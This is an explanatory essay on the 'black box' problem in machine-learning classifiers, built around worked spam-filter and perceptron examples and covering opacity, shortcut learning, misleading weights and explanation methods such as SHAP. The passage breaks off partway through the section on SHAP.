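# Why machine-learning classifiers are hard to interpret, and the "black box" problem

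## What a classifier is and what training produces

A classifier is a program that takes data about something and returns a category for it. A spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". A bank's program takes a loan application and returns "likely to repay" or "unlikely to repay", and an image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns "cat", "fire engine" or one of several hundred other names. Programmers can write a classifier line by line. In machine learning, they instead write a program that produces the classifier from examples whose right answers people already know.

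A trained classifier often works very well but can be very hard to understand. Its engineers may be able to print every number in it and measure how often it is right, and still have no good answer when an applicant asks why it turned down their loan. People call this the "black box" problem, and a research field, explainable AI, has grown up around it. The problem has several causes, and treating them as one makes it hard to tell which of them a given remedy would fix. This section begins with how people make a classifier, using an example small enough to follow by hand.

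### Scores set by hand and scores set by training

A classifier's features are the facts it receives about an example. In a spam filter, a typical feature is whether a particular word occurs in the email, written as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. An example's label is the right answer that someone has attached to it, and the learner is the program that turns labelled examples into a classifier. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos explains in *Twelve Key Ideas In Machine Learning* that a computer ordinarily receives data and a program and produces output, whereas in machine learning it receives data and the output that people want and produces a program.

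Many real systems combine hand-written and learned parts. The developers of Apache SpamAssassin, a spam filter, write its tests by hand. One test looks for replica watches, and another for a subject line all in capitals. Each test has a score. The filter adds up the scores of the tests that a message triggers and, by default, marks the message as spam if the total reaches 5. Because there are hundreds of tests and many are triggered together, the project used a learning program to set the scores instead of having developers judge how suspicious each feature seemed. Up to version 3.0.0, this was a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates sets of scores and keeps the ones that work best. A program by Henry Stern then replaced it. Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, reports that the old method took several hours on a high-end machine and the new one about 15 seconds.

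The *SpamAssassin score file* for Apache SpamAssassin 3.1 lists the scores from training to three decimal places, along with the target used to produce them, roughly one false alarm in 2,500 legitimate messages. Some of the scores look odd. In the file's first column, the test MILLION_USD is worth 2.359 points, while BILLION_DOLLARS is worth 0, which switches that test off. Nobody had to decide to treat the two amounts differently, because a training run produced the scores.

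In an older SpamAssassin score file, hosted by Apple, stronger evidence of spam gets fewer points. SpamAssassin includes a component that uses the words in a message to estimate the probability that it is spam, with a separate test for each band of probability. In the file's last column, the test for the band starting at 80% adds 2.087 points, the one starting at 95% adds 2.063, and the one starting at 99% adds 1.886. Apache's *How are the scores assigned?*, a page on the project's wiki, explains under "Confusing scores" that a message that is almost certainly spam will usually trigger plenty of other tests too, so training could lower the score for the top band and still catch the message, while flagging less legitimate mail.

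### A classifier trained on three emails

Stern's program is a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented at Cornell in the late 1950s. A perceptron multiplies each feature by a number called its weight and adds up the results. It then adds another number, the bias, which is the same for every input, and checks whether the total is above a threshold. SpamAssassin's scores are weights in this sense.

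Oregon State University's *Exploration 3.6* describes Rosenblatt's original learning rule, which needs no calculus. All the weights start at zero. The learner goes through the examples in turn, computes the total for each, and changes the weights only if the total is on the wrong side of zero or exactly zero. In those cases, it adds the example's features to the weights if the right answer was "yes" and subtracts them if it was "no". It repeats this process until it gets through all the examples without an error.

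Suppose a filter looks for three words, "click", "dollar" and "meeting", and learns from three emails. Email A contains "click" and "dollar", so its features are (1, 1, 0), and it is spam. Email B contains "dollar" and "meeting", (0, 1, 1), and is not spam. Email C contains "click" and "meeting", (1, 0, 1), and is spam. The filter classifies an email as spam if its total is above 0, and each correction raises or lowers the bias by 1.

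| Email | Total | Right answer | Correction | Weights afterwards (click, dollar, meeting) | Bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | spam | add A | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| B | 2 | not spam | subtract B | (1, 0, −1) | 0 |
| C | 0 | spam | add C | (2, 0, 0) | 1 |
| A | 3 | spam | none | (2, 0, 0) | 1 |
| B | 1 | not spam | subtract B | (2, −1, −1) | 0 |
| C | 1 | spam | none | (2, −1, −1) | 0 |

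On the third round, A totals 1, B totals −2 and C totals 1. All three are classified correctly, so the learner stops after four corrections, with weights (2, −1, −1) and a bias of 0.

The weight of 2 for "click" makes sense, since both spam emails contain the word and the legitimate one doesn't. "Dollar" occurs once in spam and once outside it, so a simple count would give it a weight of 0. Its actual weight is −1, so adding the word to an email makes the filter *less* likely to block it, a rule that hardly anyone would write by hand. In its corrections, the learner added A once, subtracted B twice and added C once, so the final weights are A − 2B + C. For "dollar", that gives 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. Nobody chose this weight, which is negative because email B happened to need correcting twice.

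"Meeting" also has a weight of −1, calculated in the same way from the same evidence, one email on each side. But most people would accept that weight without question, because legitimate mail is often about meetings. A weight can look sensible for reasons that have very little to do with how training produced it.

Another learner can store what it learns from the same three emails as a decision tree, which is a set of nested questions with a category at the end of each branch. A tree learner looks for the question that best separates the labels. Here one question is enough, because the tree can label an email spam if it contains "click" and not spam otherwise, which is probably also the rule a person would write.

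Three words allow only eight possible emails, so we can compare the two classifiers on every one. They agree on seven and differ on the email that contains all three words. The perceptron's total for that email is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is not above 0, so it lets the email through, while the tree blocks it. Both classified the three training emails correctly, and we can't tell from those emails which classifier is right about this one. With a dictionary of 100,000 words, there are 2 to the power of 100,000 possible emails, and any training set covers almost none of them.

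This is why developers hide some labelled examples, called the test set, from the learner. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which researchers accept a classifier that does well on the test set and usually put it to use. If it does badly, they change the settings and train again. This routine measures how often the classifier is right, and nobody has to read the rule to carry it out.

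### Hidden layers, loss and gradient descent

A perceptron can't represent some rules. Suppose an email is spam if it contains exactly one of the words "dollar" and "meeting". If an email with neither word has a total of 0 or below, and either word alone lifts the total above 0, then both together lift it higher still, so no choice of weights can classify an email with both words as not spam. A decision tree can represent this rule with two checks. It first checks for "dollar", then checks for "meeting" on both branches, with the spam and non-spam labels swapped between them.

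A neural network can compute the exactly-one-word rule with a hidden layer, a row of small units between the features and the final total. Each unit takes its own weighted sum of the features and passes it through a simple function, called the activation function. Two units are enough for this rule. One computes "dollar" minus "meeting", the other computes "meeting" minus "dollar", and both replace any negative result with 0. The output is the sum of the two units, which is 1 when exactly one of the words is present and 0 when both or neither are.

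That network is readable because a person designed it and gave each unit an obvious meaning, such as "dollar without meeting". When a learning algorithm sets the weights instead, the units compute whatever helped to get the labels right, and no one has specified what that is. The number of values to set also grows quickly. The three-email perceptron has four, three weights and a bias. Adding two hidden units between the same three words and the output raises the total to eleven.

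Rosenblatt's rule can't set the weights of hidden units, because the labels specify only the right output, not what a hidden unit should have computed. The usual training methods for networks therefore use a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's output is from the label. Stein and Raidl give two common losses. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The squared loss is the square of the difference between label and output, so if spam has the label 1, an output of 0.9 for a spam email gives a loss of 0.01 and an output of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.64.

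The 0-1 loss is closer to what most users want to know, but it is a poor guide for the search. Changing a weight very slightly almost never flips an answer, so the loss stays where it was and gives no hint about which way to go. The squared loss changes a little with nearly every change of a weight. That lets the learner work out, for each weight separately, whether raising it would make the loss go up or down, and then move the weight the other way. The method is called gradient descent, and one step of it looks like this:

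new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here wᵢ is one of the weights and L is the loss on the current example. The slope ∂L/∂wᵢ is how fast the loss rises as this weight rises while the others stay fixed. The learning rate ε, usually a small number, sets the length of the step. The learner applies the formula to every weight, on one example after another or on small batches, and typically goes through the training data many times.

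Stern's program is a perceptron that learns this way. It uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1, so that even a small change in the weights changes the output. When all the weights are still zero, the output for email A is 0.5, but its label is 1. Stern's formula gives a correction of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, times the learning rate. When the output for the same email reaches 0.95, the correction falls to about 0.002. The final weights are the sum of thousands of these small corrections, which is how a spam test comes to be worth 2.359 points.

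### Interpretability and two kinds of opacity

A model is what training produces, and a classifier is one kind of model. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs, and opacity is the lack of that understanding. Both depend on the person. For example, a SpamAssassin developer can easily read a score file that most of the people whose mail it helps sort would not understand.

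In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three often confused obstacles to understanding these systems. The first is secrecy, where a company hides its system from competitors or from people who would try to game it. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people can't read code even when it is public. The third is a mismatch between how these systems work, by adjusting a very large number of quantities against one another all at once, and how people reason, with a few meaningful factors at a time. Publishing the code would address the secrecy, and teaching people to read it would address the illiteracy, but neither would remove the mismatch, which is what makes classifiers hard to interpret in the sense meant here. SpamAssassin is a mild example. Its code and scores are public and many of its users are programmers, yet its developers still had to write a note explaining why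 better evidence of spam can get fewer points.

The mismatch can make two questions hard to answer. A model has prediction opacity when experts who inspect it can't explain why it gives its outputs, and training opacity when they can't explain how the training data led to its parameters (its weights and biases). These names are not settled. Anders Søgaard calls prediction opacity "inference-opacity", and Florian Boge makes a roughly similar distinction between "what-opacity" (what did the network learn?) and "how-opacity" (how did it learn it?). Stein and Raidl prefer "learning opacity" for a broader notion that covers anything puzzling about how the weights change during training.

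The three-email perceptron has neither kind. Anyone can list its answers for all eight possible emails and see which weights produced each one, and the formula A − 2B + C gives every weight in terms of the data. This kind of tracing fails in a network with hidden layers. The slope in the gradient-descent formula depends on potentially all the current weights, and every step changes them, so the effect of one email on one weight depends on everything that came before it.

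Stein and Raidl point out that researchers who have the learning algorithm, its settings, the training data and the source code have a complete description of the process, yet still find it hard to predict even roughly how training will go, so secrecy isn't the cause. The starting values of a network's weights, which are usually small random numbers, can alone make a large difference. Stein and Raidl cite one experiment in which a network trained successfully with one method of drawing those numbers and failed to train at all with another. In a second experiment, the choice of method changed the error on the test set by as much as 12 percentage points. Researchers have few principles for choosing a good method in advance, and in practice they often guess.

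## Why training works without anyone understanding the rule

Researchers can guess at a network's starting values and still often end up with a classifier that works. This is possible because the loss depends only on the classifier's output and the label, not on how the classifier got from the input to the output. Two classifiers that give the same outputs therefore have the same loss, even if people can explain only one of them.

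The hand-designed network for detecting exactly one of the words "dollar" and "meeting" had two hidden units, one for "dollar" without "meeting" and one for "meeting" without "dollar". A different pair of units gives the same answers. One counts how many of the two words the email contains, the other is 1 if it contains both and 0 otherwise, and the output is the count minus twice the second unit. A larger network could contain all four units and take half its output from each pair. This network would also give the same answers, but anyone trying to interpret it would have to work out that it computes one simple rule in two different ways. All three networks have zero loss on every possible email. At zero loss the slopes are also zero, so gradient descent would leave the four-unit network unchanged if training reached it.

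Developers can add terms to the loss, and many add a penalty for large weights because it tends to improve a classifier's answers on new data. But a classifier with small weights can still be hard for a person to understand, and ordinary training includes no penalty for that.

### Distinctions that nobody can write down

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) compared how much programmers know about different kinds of program. Someone who writes a program line by line can explain every step, and an observer can check the explanation. Expert systems store their knowledge as explicit rules, such as rules for diagnosing motor faults. Their programmers may not know the order in which the software will apply the rules, but they can still find a bad rule and correct it.

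A neural network has no such list, and it can learn distinctions for which its trainer has no algorithm because the trainer never has to state them. Matthias's example is reading distorted characters, which is very hard to program by hand but was almost trivial for neural networks even then. Most people can tell a smudged 3 from a smudged 8, but hardly anyone could write down how they do it. They can still label the examples, which is all that training requires of them. This is a large part of the method's appeal, since a developer who could write a good rule would often have little reason to train a network.

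Matthias went further and called networks black boxes, whose contents people can only infer by feeding in test patterns and watching the output. He compared this to examinations and psychological tests, which people use because they can't look into one another's heads. His claim was too strong, because researchers have since built tools that recover some of what a network computes. But training works just as well without those tools, so his point about the trainer still holds.

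### Rules that change in use

A spam filter with fixed scores stops changing when training ends. Matthias was more worried about systems that keep learning while in use. He describes a ninety-floor office tower where a program controls the sixteen elevators using reinforcement learning. The program tries actions and adjusts its own parameters according to the results. If a conference occupies the 34th floor for a week, the program should learn to keep idle elevators there, and stop doing so when the conference ends. Because it learns only by trying actions, some of its choices will be bad. A developer can't remove these errors without stopping the system from adapting.

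Suppose an elevator that keeps learning while in use leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but the proof doesn't cover any particular ride. Testing is also limited, because what an engineer learns about the system this week may no longer be true next week, whereas a fixed score file stays the same while someone studies it.

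Matthias argued that such machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control over these machines. Society must then either give them up, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible under its traditional ideas of responsibility. Mittelstadt and colleagues (2016), in *The ethics of algorithms*, draw on Matthias in an overview of algorithms that make decisions or advise on them. They warn that gaps between how algorithms operate and how well people understand their ethical implications can severely harm individuals, groups and societies.

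Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that there is, if anything, too much responsibility here. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against, and Kiener thinks this is enough to make him answerable to the family. By the same test, the engineers, testers, regulators and users of a self-driving car may all be answerable for a crash. The problem is then practical, because nobody can call all of these people to account, and singling out a few would be unjust. Kiener answers the objection that there is still nobody to *blame* by saying that a working system of answerability would leave little need for blame, except where an inquiry finds fault.

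Kiener's driver can meet his obligation by saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. An engineer could say the same about a classifier that nobody understands. So Kiener explains well who owes the victims an account, but that account needn't explain why the system did what it did. Matthias has since turned his attention to power and money. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he says that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

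### Why a full record of training is not enough

Developers can record every weight at every step of training, so they might hope to understand a rule by watching it form. Stein and Raidl argue that this helps much less than it seems to. They treat the training of a neural network as a complex system, like the weather or an animal population, in which many parts affect one another and small differences can grow. (Anders Søgaard had already examined possible reasons for training opacity, though not this kind of complexity.)

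In one formula from population biology, a population of size x in one generation has size 4x(1 − x) in the next. Starting from 0.51, the formula gives about 0.530 after ten generations. Starting from 0.52, it gives about 0.996. The rule fits on one line, but nobody could guess either result without doing the arithmetic.

The final weights of the three-email spam filter also depend on its starting weights. When all the weights started at zero, the learner ended with (2, −1, −1) for "click", "dollar" and "meeting". If the weight for "click" starts at 1 instead, the filter classifies email A correctly from the outset, the learner makes one correction each for B and C, and training stops at (2, −1, 0), with a bias of 0 as before. Both filters classify all three training emails correctly, but the new one treats "meeting" as neutral and blocks an email containing all three words, which the old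 one let through. The order of the emails doesn't matter in this example. When the weights start at zero, all six possible orders lead to the same final weights.

Stern's correction formula multiplies the error by the slope of an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. For a spam email, where the right output is 1, an output of 0.5 gives a correction of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, times the learning rate. An output of 0.01 is much further from the right answer, but its correction is only 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, times the learning rate. This helps explain why a network with hidden layers may train extremely slowly, or not at all, if its starting weights put many hidden units on the flat parts of their curves.

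Stein and Raidl take this explanation from Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, who in 2010 also found the 12-point gap in test error between two ways of drawing the starting weights. The two methods differed only in the parameters of the probability distribution. Stein and Raidl note that the gap is about as large as the fall in the winning error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest between 2012 and 2017, from 16% to 2.3%. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the starting weights, since the gap occurred with one particular activation function. Glorot and Bengio also proposed a better way to draw the weights, which became standard. This reduced the problem, though researchers still can't predict much from a given choice of starting values.

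Feedback between the weights is harder to avoid. In the smallest possible case, a hidden unit multiplies the input x by a weight w, and the output multiplies the result by another weight v. The output is then vwx. If the label is y, the slope of the squared loss for w is

∂L/∂w = −2(y − vwx)vx

which contains v twice. Suppose that the input and the label are both 1, w is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. If v is 0.5, one step of gradient descent raises w to 0.575. If v is 2, the output is already correct and w stays at 0.5. If v is −0.5, the same step on the same example lowers w to 0.375. The learner is meanwhile changing v as well, by a formula that contains w. In a large network, millions of weights affect one another like this at every step, and there may be no short answer to the question of why one of them went up.

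Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey, where each successful hunt changes the size of the populations, which affects the next hunt. They cautiously suggest that feedback may be one reason researchers struggle to find a usable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Without one, researchers have to run experiments and generalise from the results. This brings problems such as experiments that favour the result the researchers want and findings that others can't reproduce.

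Training also depends on the data, and people can't always see which differences in the data will matter. In an experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, a change to one training image, too slight for a person to notice, reversed the trained classifier's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Koh and Liang had designed the change to do damage, so an accidental one would presumably do much less. The order of the examples can matter as well. Bengio and other colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with easy cases such as squares and circles. Its accuracy on new shapes depended on when they switched to harder examples.

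Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", because a learner without this sensitivity and feedback would no longer learn as neural networks do. They suspect that reducing opacity might be a "pipe dream" unless developers build interpretable systems from the start.

Stein and Raidl are probably right that these properties are here to stay, but that doesn't mean the opacity is permanent. The three-email filter depends on its starting weights and its data, yet anyone can trace each of its weights, so sensitivity seems to cause opacity only when there is also too much to follow. People can also understand systems with feedback at a coarser level. Stein and Raidl note that biologists can describe how populations of predators and prey change without tracking individual animals, and suggest looking for a similar level of description for training. People can also,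 at least in principle, understand a finished rule without knowing how training arrived at it. Stein and Raidl's evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that full access to a training run doesn't guarantee understanding it.

### What a test set can miss

Operators who can't check the rule rely on the test set, which is a good guide to how often a classifier will be right about more examples of the same kind. But developers usually split one collection of data into training and test sets. Any quirk in how that data was collected will appear in both sets, and a classifier that exploits it will do well on both.

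In a well-known case from the mid-1990s, a large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum of the features. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The project chose logistic regression anyway, because a third method, which learned if-then rules, had produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying.

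The rule correctly described the patients in the data. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But the rule would have been a terrible guide for deciding whom to send home, because asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous for patients who don't get that care.

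The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as removing the asthma feature and training again. They were more worried about what else the network might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received especially prompt care, the network might have recommended sending them home too. The logistic regression model had the same problem, but the researchers could find its weight for asthma and change it. Nobody saw the asthma rule inside the network. Caruana and colleagues infer that it was there because a less accurate learner had found it.

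Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients with 46 features each. About 11% of the patients had died. They trained a new model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model adds up a separate graph for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, so a doctor can look at every part of it. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project hadn't noticed, and the team suspects that earlier and more aggressive care explains these as well. A missing result for one blood test also lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors tended not to order the test for patients who seemed healthy. In a 2017 talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such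 As Health Care*, Caruana said his team believes the 1990s network had learned the chest-pain pattern too.

Testing doesn't expose this problem. The asthma patients in the test set had generally gone to intensive care too, so a model that associates asthma with low risk scores better, as Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. He adds that the model would work well for a health insurer, presumably because an insurer wants to predict outcomes under the usual care, but that it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. A larger test set from the same hospitals would contain the same pattern, so it wouldn't help.

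A copyright tag caused similar trouble in image recognition. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images with labels for 20 kinds of object. (Clever Hans was a horse that could supposedly count.) One classifier was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, which turns small patches of an image into statistics and takes a weighted sum of them. The two recognized horses almost equally well, as measured by average precision, which is how reliably a classifier ranks images with horses above images without them. The network scored 81.60% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45%.

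To find out what each classifier was using, the researchers divided its output score among the pixels of the image and displayed the shares as a heatmap. For the network, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, they highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse images had a copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier returned "horse".

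The edited images are better evidence than the heatmaps because they show directly that the tag changes the answer. Anyone could have made these edits without looking inside the classifier, but they would first have needed a reason to suspect the tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an overview of the field, the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition did not notice it for many years.

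Only a fifth of the horse images had the tag, so it can't explain the whole score. Many of the other horse pictures came from show-jumping events, and the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. It recognised boats mainly by the water and labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. These shortcuts worked on the test set because its photographs had the same typical backgrounds.

The deep network had the more sensible rule for horses, even though people usually regard such networks as harder to interpret. Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two explanations for its better performance. The Fisher vector method computes separate statistics for different areas of an image, which makes it easy to exploit a mark that is always near the same corner. The network had also trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection including zebras and sorrel horses, before it trained on PASCAL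 VOC.

But the network had a shortcut of its own. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. In pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they checked the heatmaps by eye, and found it only after using a program to sort them into groups.

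## What the learned weights say when they are read

Heatmaps reveal shortcuts like this one indirectly, but a developer who has the classifier can also read its weights. Jenna Burrell tried this in the 2016 paper that separated the three kinds of opacity, using a small spam filter and a small classifier of handwritten digits from the exercises of an online machine-learning course. Burrell had the code, the data and every weight, so secrecy can't explain whatever remained unclear.

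### A spam filter, word by word

The spam filter adds up word weights just as the perceptron does, but it learns them with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between spam and legitimate mail. The features are the presence or absence of 1,899 words. According to *Support vector machines to build a spam classifier*, a write-up of the exercise, these are the words that occur at least 100 times in the corpus, and practical filters often use 10,000 to 50,000.

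Because every feature is 0 or 1, a word's weight is exactly what its presence adds to the total. "Our" adds 0.50 and "click" adds 0.46. The course's script, *ex6 spam*, prints the fifteen words with the highest weights, with a comment that the classifier, informally, "thinks" these are the most likely indicators of spam. Few people would have picked "our". Once they see it on the list, they can easily think of a reason, perhaps that companies write about "our products" and friends don't, but nothing in the weight confirms that reason.

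"Nigeria" has a weight of about −0.002, so adding it to an email makes almost no difference, and very slightly lowers the spam score. This is good evidence that the filter has no bias against the word itself. Someone writing from Lagos on honest business might well worry about such a bias, since the country's name has become shorthand for emails in which a stranger promises a fortune. One look at the list of weights is enough to check for it, whereas a test set would help only if somebody had thought to include the right emails.

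Burrell also gave the filter a scam email of this kind, which it classified as spam. When she removed the mentions of money and the word "please", the filter let the email through. "Beloved" and "trust worthy", which many human readers would notice first, had no effect on the result. People recognise such an email by its story, in which a stranger flatters them, mentions a large sum and asks for their trust. The filter only adds up the weights of individual words, so it would give the same total if the words were shuffled. Saying that it caught the email because of its polite pleading would be a human interpretation of that total.

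The sum is also hard to summarise. Suppose an email contains 120 of the 1,899 words, and 20 of them each have a weight of 0.03. Together those 20 add 0.6, which is more than "our" adds, yet none would appear on a list of the top words. There may also be many sets of words whose removal would let the email through. Burrell's experiment found one such set, which isn't quite the same as finding the only reason for the decision.

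### Twenty-five hidden units

The digit recogniser is a neural network. Its features are the 400 pixels of a 20-by-20 image, which it passes through 25 hidden units to ten outputs, one for each digit. It has 10,285 weights and biases in total. Each hidden unit has one weight per pixel, so a researcher can arrange those weights in a square and view them as a picture.

Burrell found that the 25 hidden units did not divide the task as a human designer might, with one unit detecting a horizontal bar and another detecting a loop, so that an 8 could be described as two loops. A second training run on the same data produced different units. Some of that difference could be trivial, because swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves every output unchanged. Even so, a researcher who worked out what the seventh unit does would have learned about one trained network, not about how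 networks in general recognise digits.

The spam filter's weights were easier to read partly because each belonged to a word, and words mean something on their own, unlike single pixels. Later researchers have had more success interpreting the internal features of much larger networks, using better methods than looking at the weights.

### Why a weight can change sign

Even in a linear model with meaningful features, a weight can be misleading if the features are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together. Suppose a training set contains 200 emails, and we look at only two words, "please" and "money".

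| Words in the email | Emails | Spam | Share that is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| "please" and "money" | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| "money" only | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| "please" only | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| neither | 80 | 24 | 30% |

Of the 100 emails with "please", 50 are spam. Of the 100 without it, 40 are. A linear model that has only this feature and minimises the squared loss will therefore learn

score = 0.40 + 0.10 × please

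and anyone reading it would conclude that "please" is a mild sign of spam. If the developer adds "money" as a second feature and trains again on the same emails, the result is

score = 0.30 − 0.20 × please + 0.50 × money

which matches all four rows of the table exactly. "Please" now counts against spam. It had seemed suspicious only because 80 of the 100 emails that contained it also mentioned money. Among emails that mention money, and also among those that don't, the ones with "please" are less likely to be spam.

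There is a general formula for this. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of two features with the label, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. If all the variables have the same spread, the first feature's weight is r₁ when it is alone in the model, and

(r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

when the second feature is there too. For positive correlations, the sign flips whenever r₂r₁₂ is larger than r₁. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) works through a case with correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, in which the weight goes from 0.5 to −0.167. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) uses the name Simpson's paradox for such reversals, and calls them a paradox because people expect both numbers to measure the "impact" of the same feature.

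Neither weight for "please" is a mistake. The first compares all emails that contain the word with all that don't, and the second compares emails that are alike in whether they mention money. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a medical example. Vaccination may go with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. (Presumably the people most at risk are also the likeliest to get the vaccine.)

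This makes it risky to check a model by asking whether its signs look right. According to *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014), the signs in many linear models conflict with what experts in the field believe, because the variables are correlated. An expert who "corrected" the weight of "please" from −0.20 to 0.10 and left the other weights unchanged would raise the score of emails with both words to 0.90, although only 60% of them are spam.

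It also limits what Burrell can conclude from the weight for "Nigeria". That weight measures the effect of the word when the other 1,898 are held fixed. If honest mail from Nigeria tends to contain other words with high weights, the filter could still block too much of it, and the weight of −0.002 would not show this.

### Features that matter without being informative

A feature can have a large weight even when it has no connection with the right answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to subtract the baseline. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

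*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest version, in which the first feature is the signal plus a disturbance and the second is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the weights are 1 and −1. Because the weights are equal in size, the two features look equally important, even though the second cannot predict the signal on its own.

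Haufe and colleagues conclude that a high weight on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, doesn't prove that a model treats it as a sign of the outcome. The model may be using it to remove the attribute's influence from other features. They also argue that simple models have this problem as well as complicated ones, because interpreting either requires knowing how the features in the data are related.

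A learned weight accurately describes what the model computes. If two patients have the same blood pressure but different ages, the model gives them different scores. But the weight on age can't be trusted to show whether age is linked to the disease.

For the second purpose, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes a remedy that Haufe and other colleagues proposed in 2014. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. In the simplest version above, the suppressor's covariance is 0 if signal and disturbance are unrelated. In the two-word spam filter, "please" gets a positive value again (0.025, against 0.095 for "money"), despite its weight of −0.20. A developer could publish either the weights or the covariances as the filter's "important words",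 but "please" would point towards spam only in the list of covariances.

### When a weight no longer belongs to one feature

Developers often transform the features before training. Principal component analysis, one of the commonest methods, replaces correlated features with combinations of them, starting with the combination that varies most across the examples. For "please" and "money", the first component is their sum and the second is their difference, apart from a constant scale. The sum accounts for 80% of the variation, so a developer who wants a smaller model might keep it and drop the difference. Training then gives

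score = 0.30 + 0.15 × (please + money)

and "please" counts towards spam again, with the same weight as "money". The same 200 emails have now produced weights of 0.10, −0.20 and 0.15 for one word.

If the developer keeps both components, no information is lost. The weights of 0.15 for the sum and −0.35 for the difference convert back to −0.20 for "please" and 0.50 for "money". With 1,899 words, each component is typically a mixture of nearly all of them. The developer can still convert the weights back, but someone who reads only that component 12 has a weight of 0.3 learns very little. Lipton similarly argues that people can't understand a model part by part when its inputs are highly engineered or anonymous, because the parts have no meaning to them.

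A kernel is a function that measures how similar two examples are. In a classifier that uses one, the weights belong to emails from the training set instead of words. The classifier compares a new email with those emails, multiplies each similarity by the matching weight, and adds up the results.

One simple kernel counts the words two emails have in common and squares the count. Two emails that share three words have a similarity of 9, of which 3 comes from the single words and 6 from the three pairs of words, each counted twice. So the classifier behaves as if it had a weight for each of the 1,899 words and for each of about 1.8 million pairs, though the computer never has to calculate them. The Gaussian kernel, another common choice, corresponds to infinitely many features, so nobody could list all the weights. The developer can still find out which training emails contributed most to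 a decision, but would then have to explain what makes them similar to the new one.

### How faithful are the short lists?

Few people affected by a classifier will read 1,899 weights. They usually get a short list, such as the ten most important words. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for making these lists, and both work on almost any model. LIME makes many small random changes to an example, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for the example and its average output, and uses a formula from game theory to divide that difference among the features.

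*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) shows that in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. If "our" has a weight of 0.5 and appears in 60% of emails, its presence contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and its absence contributes −0.30. A list of the most important words can therefore include words that aren't in the email.

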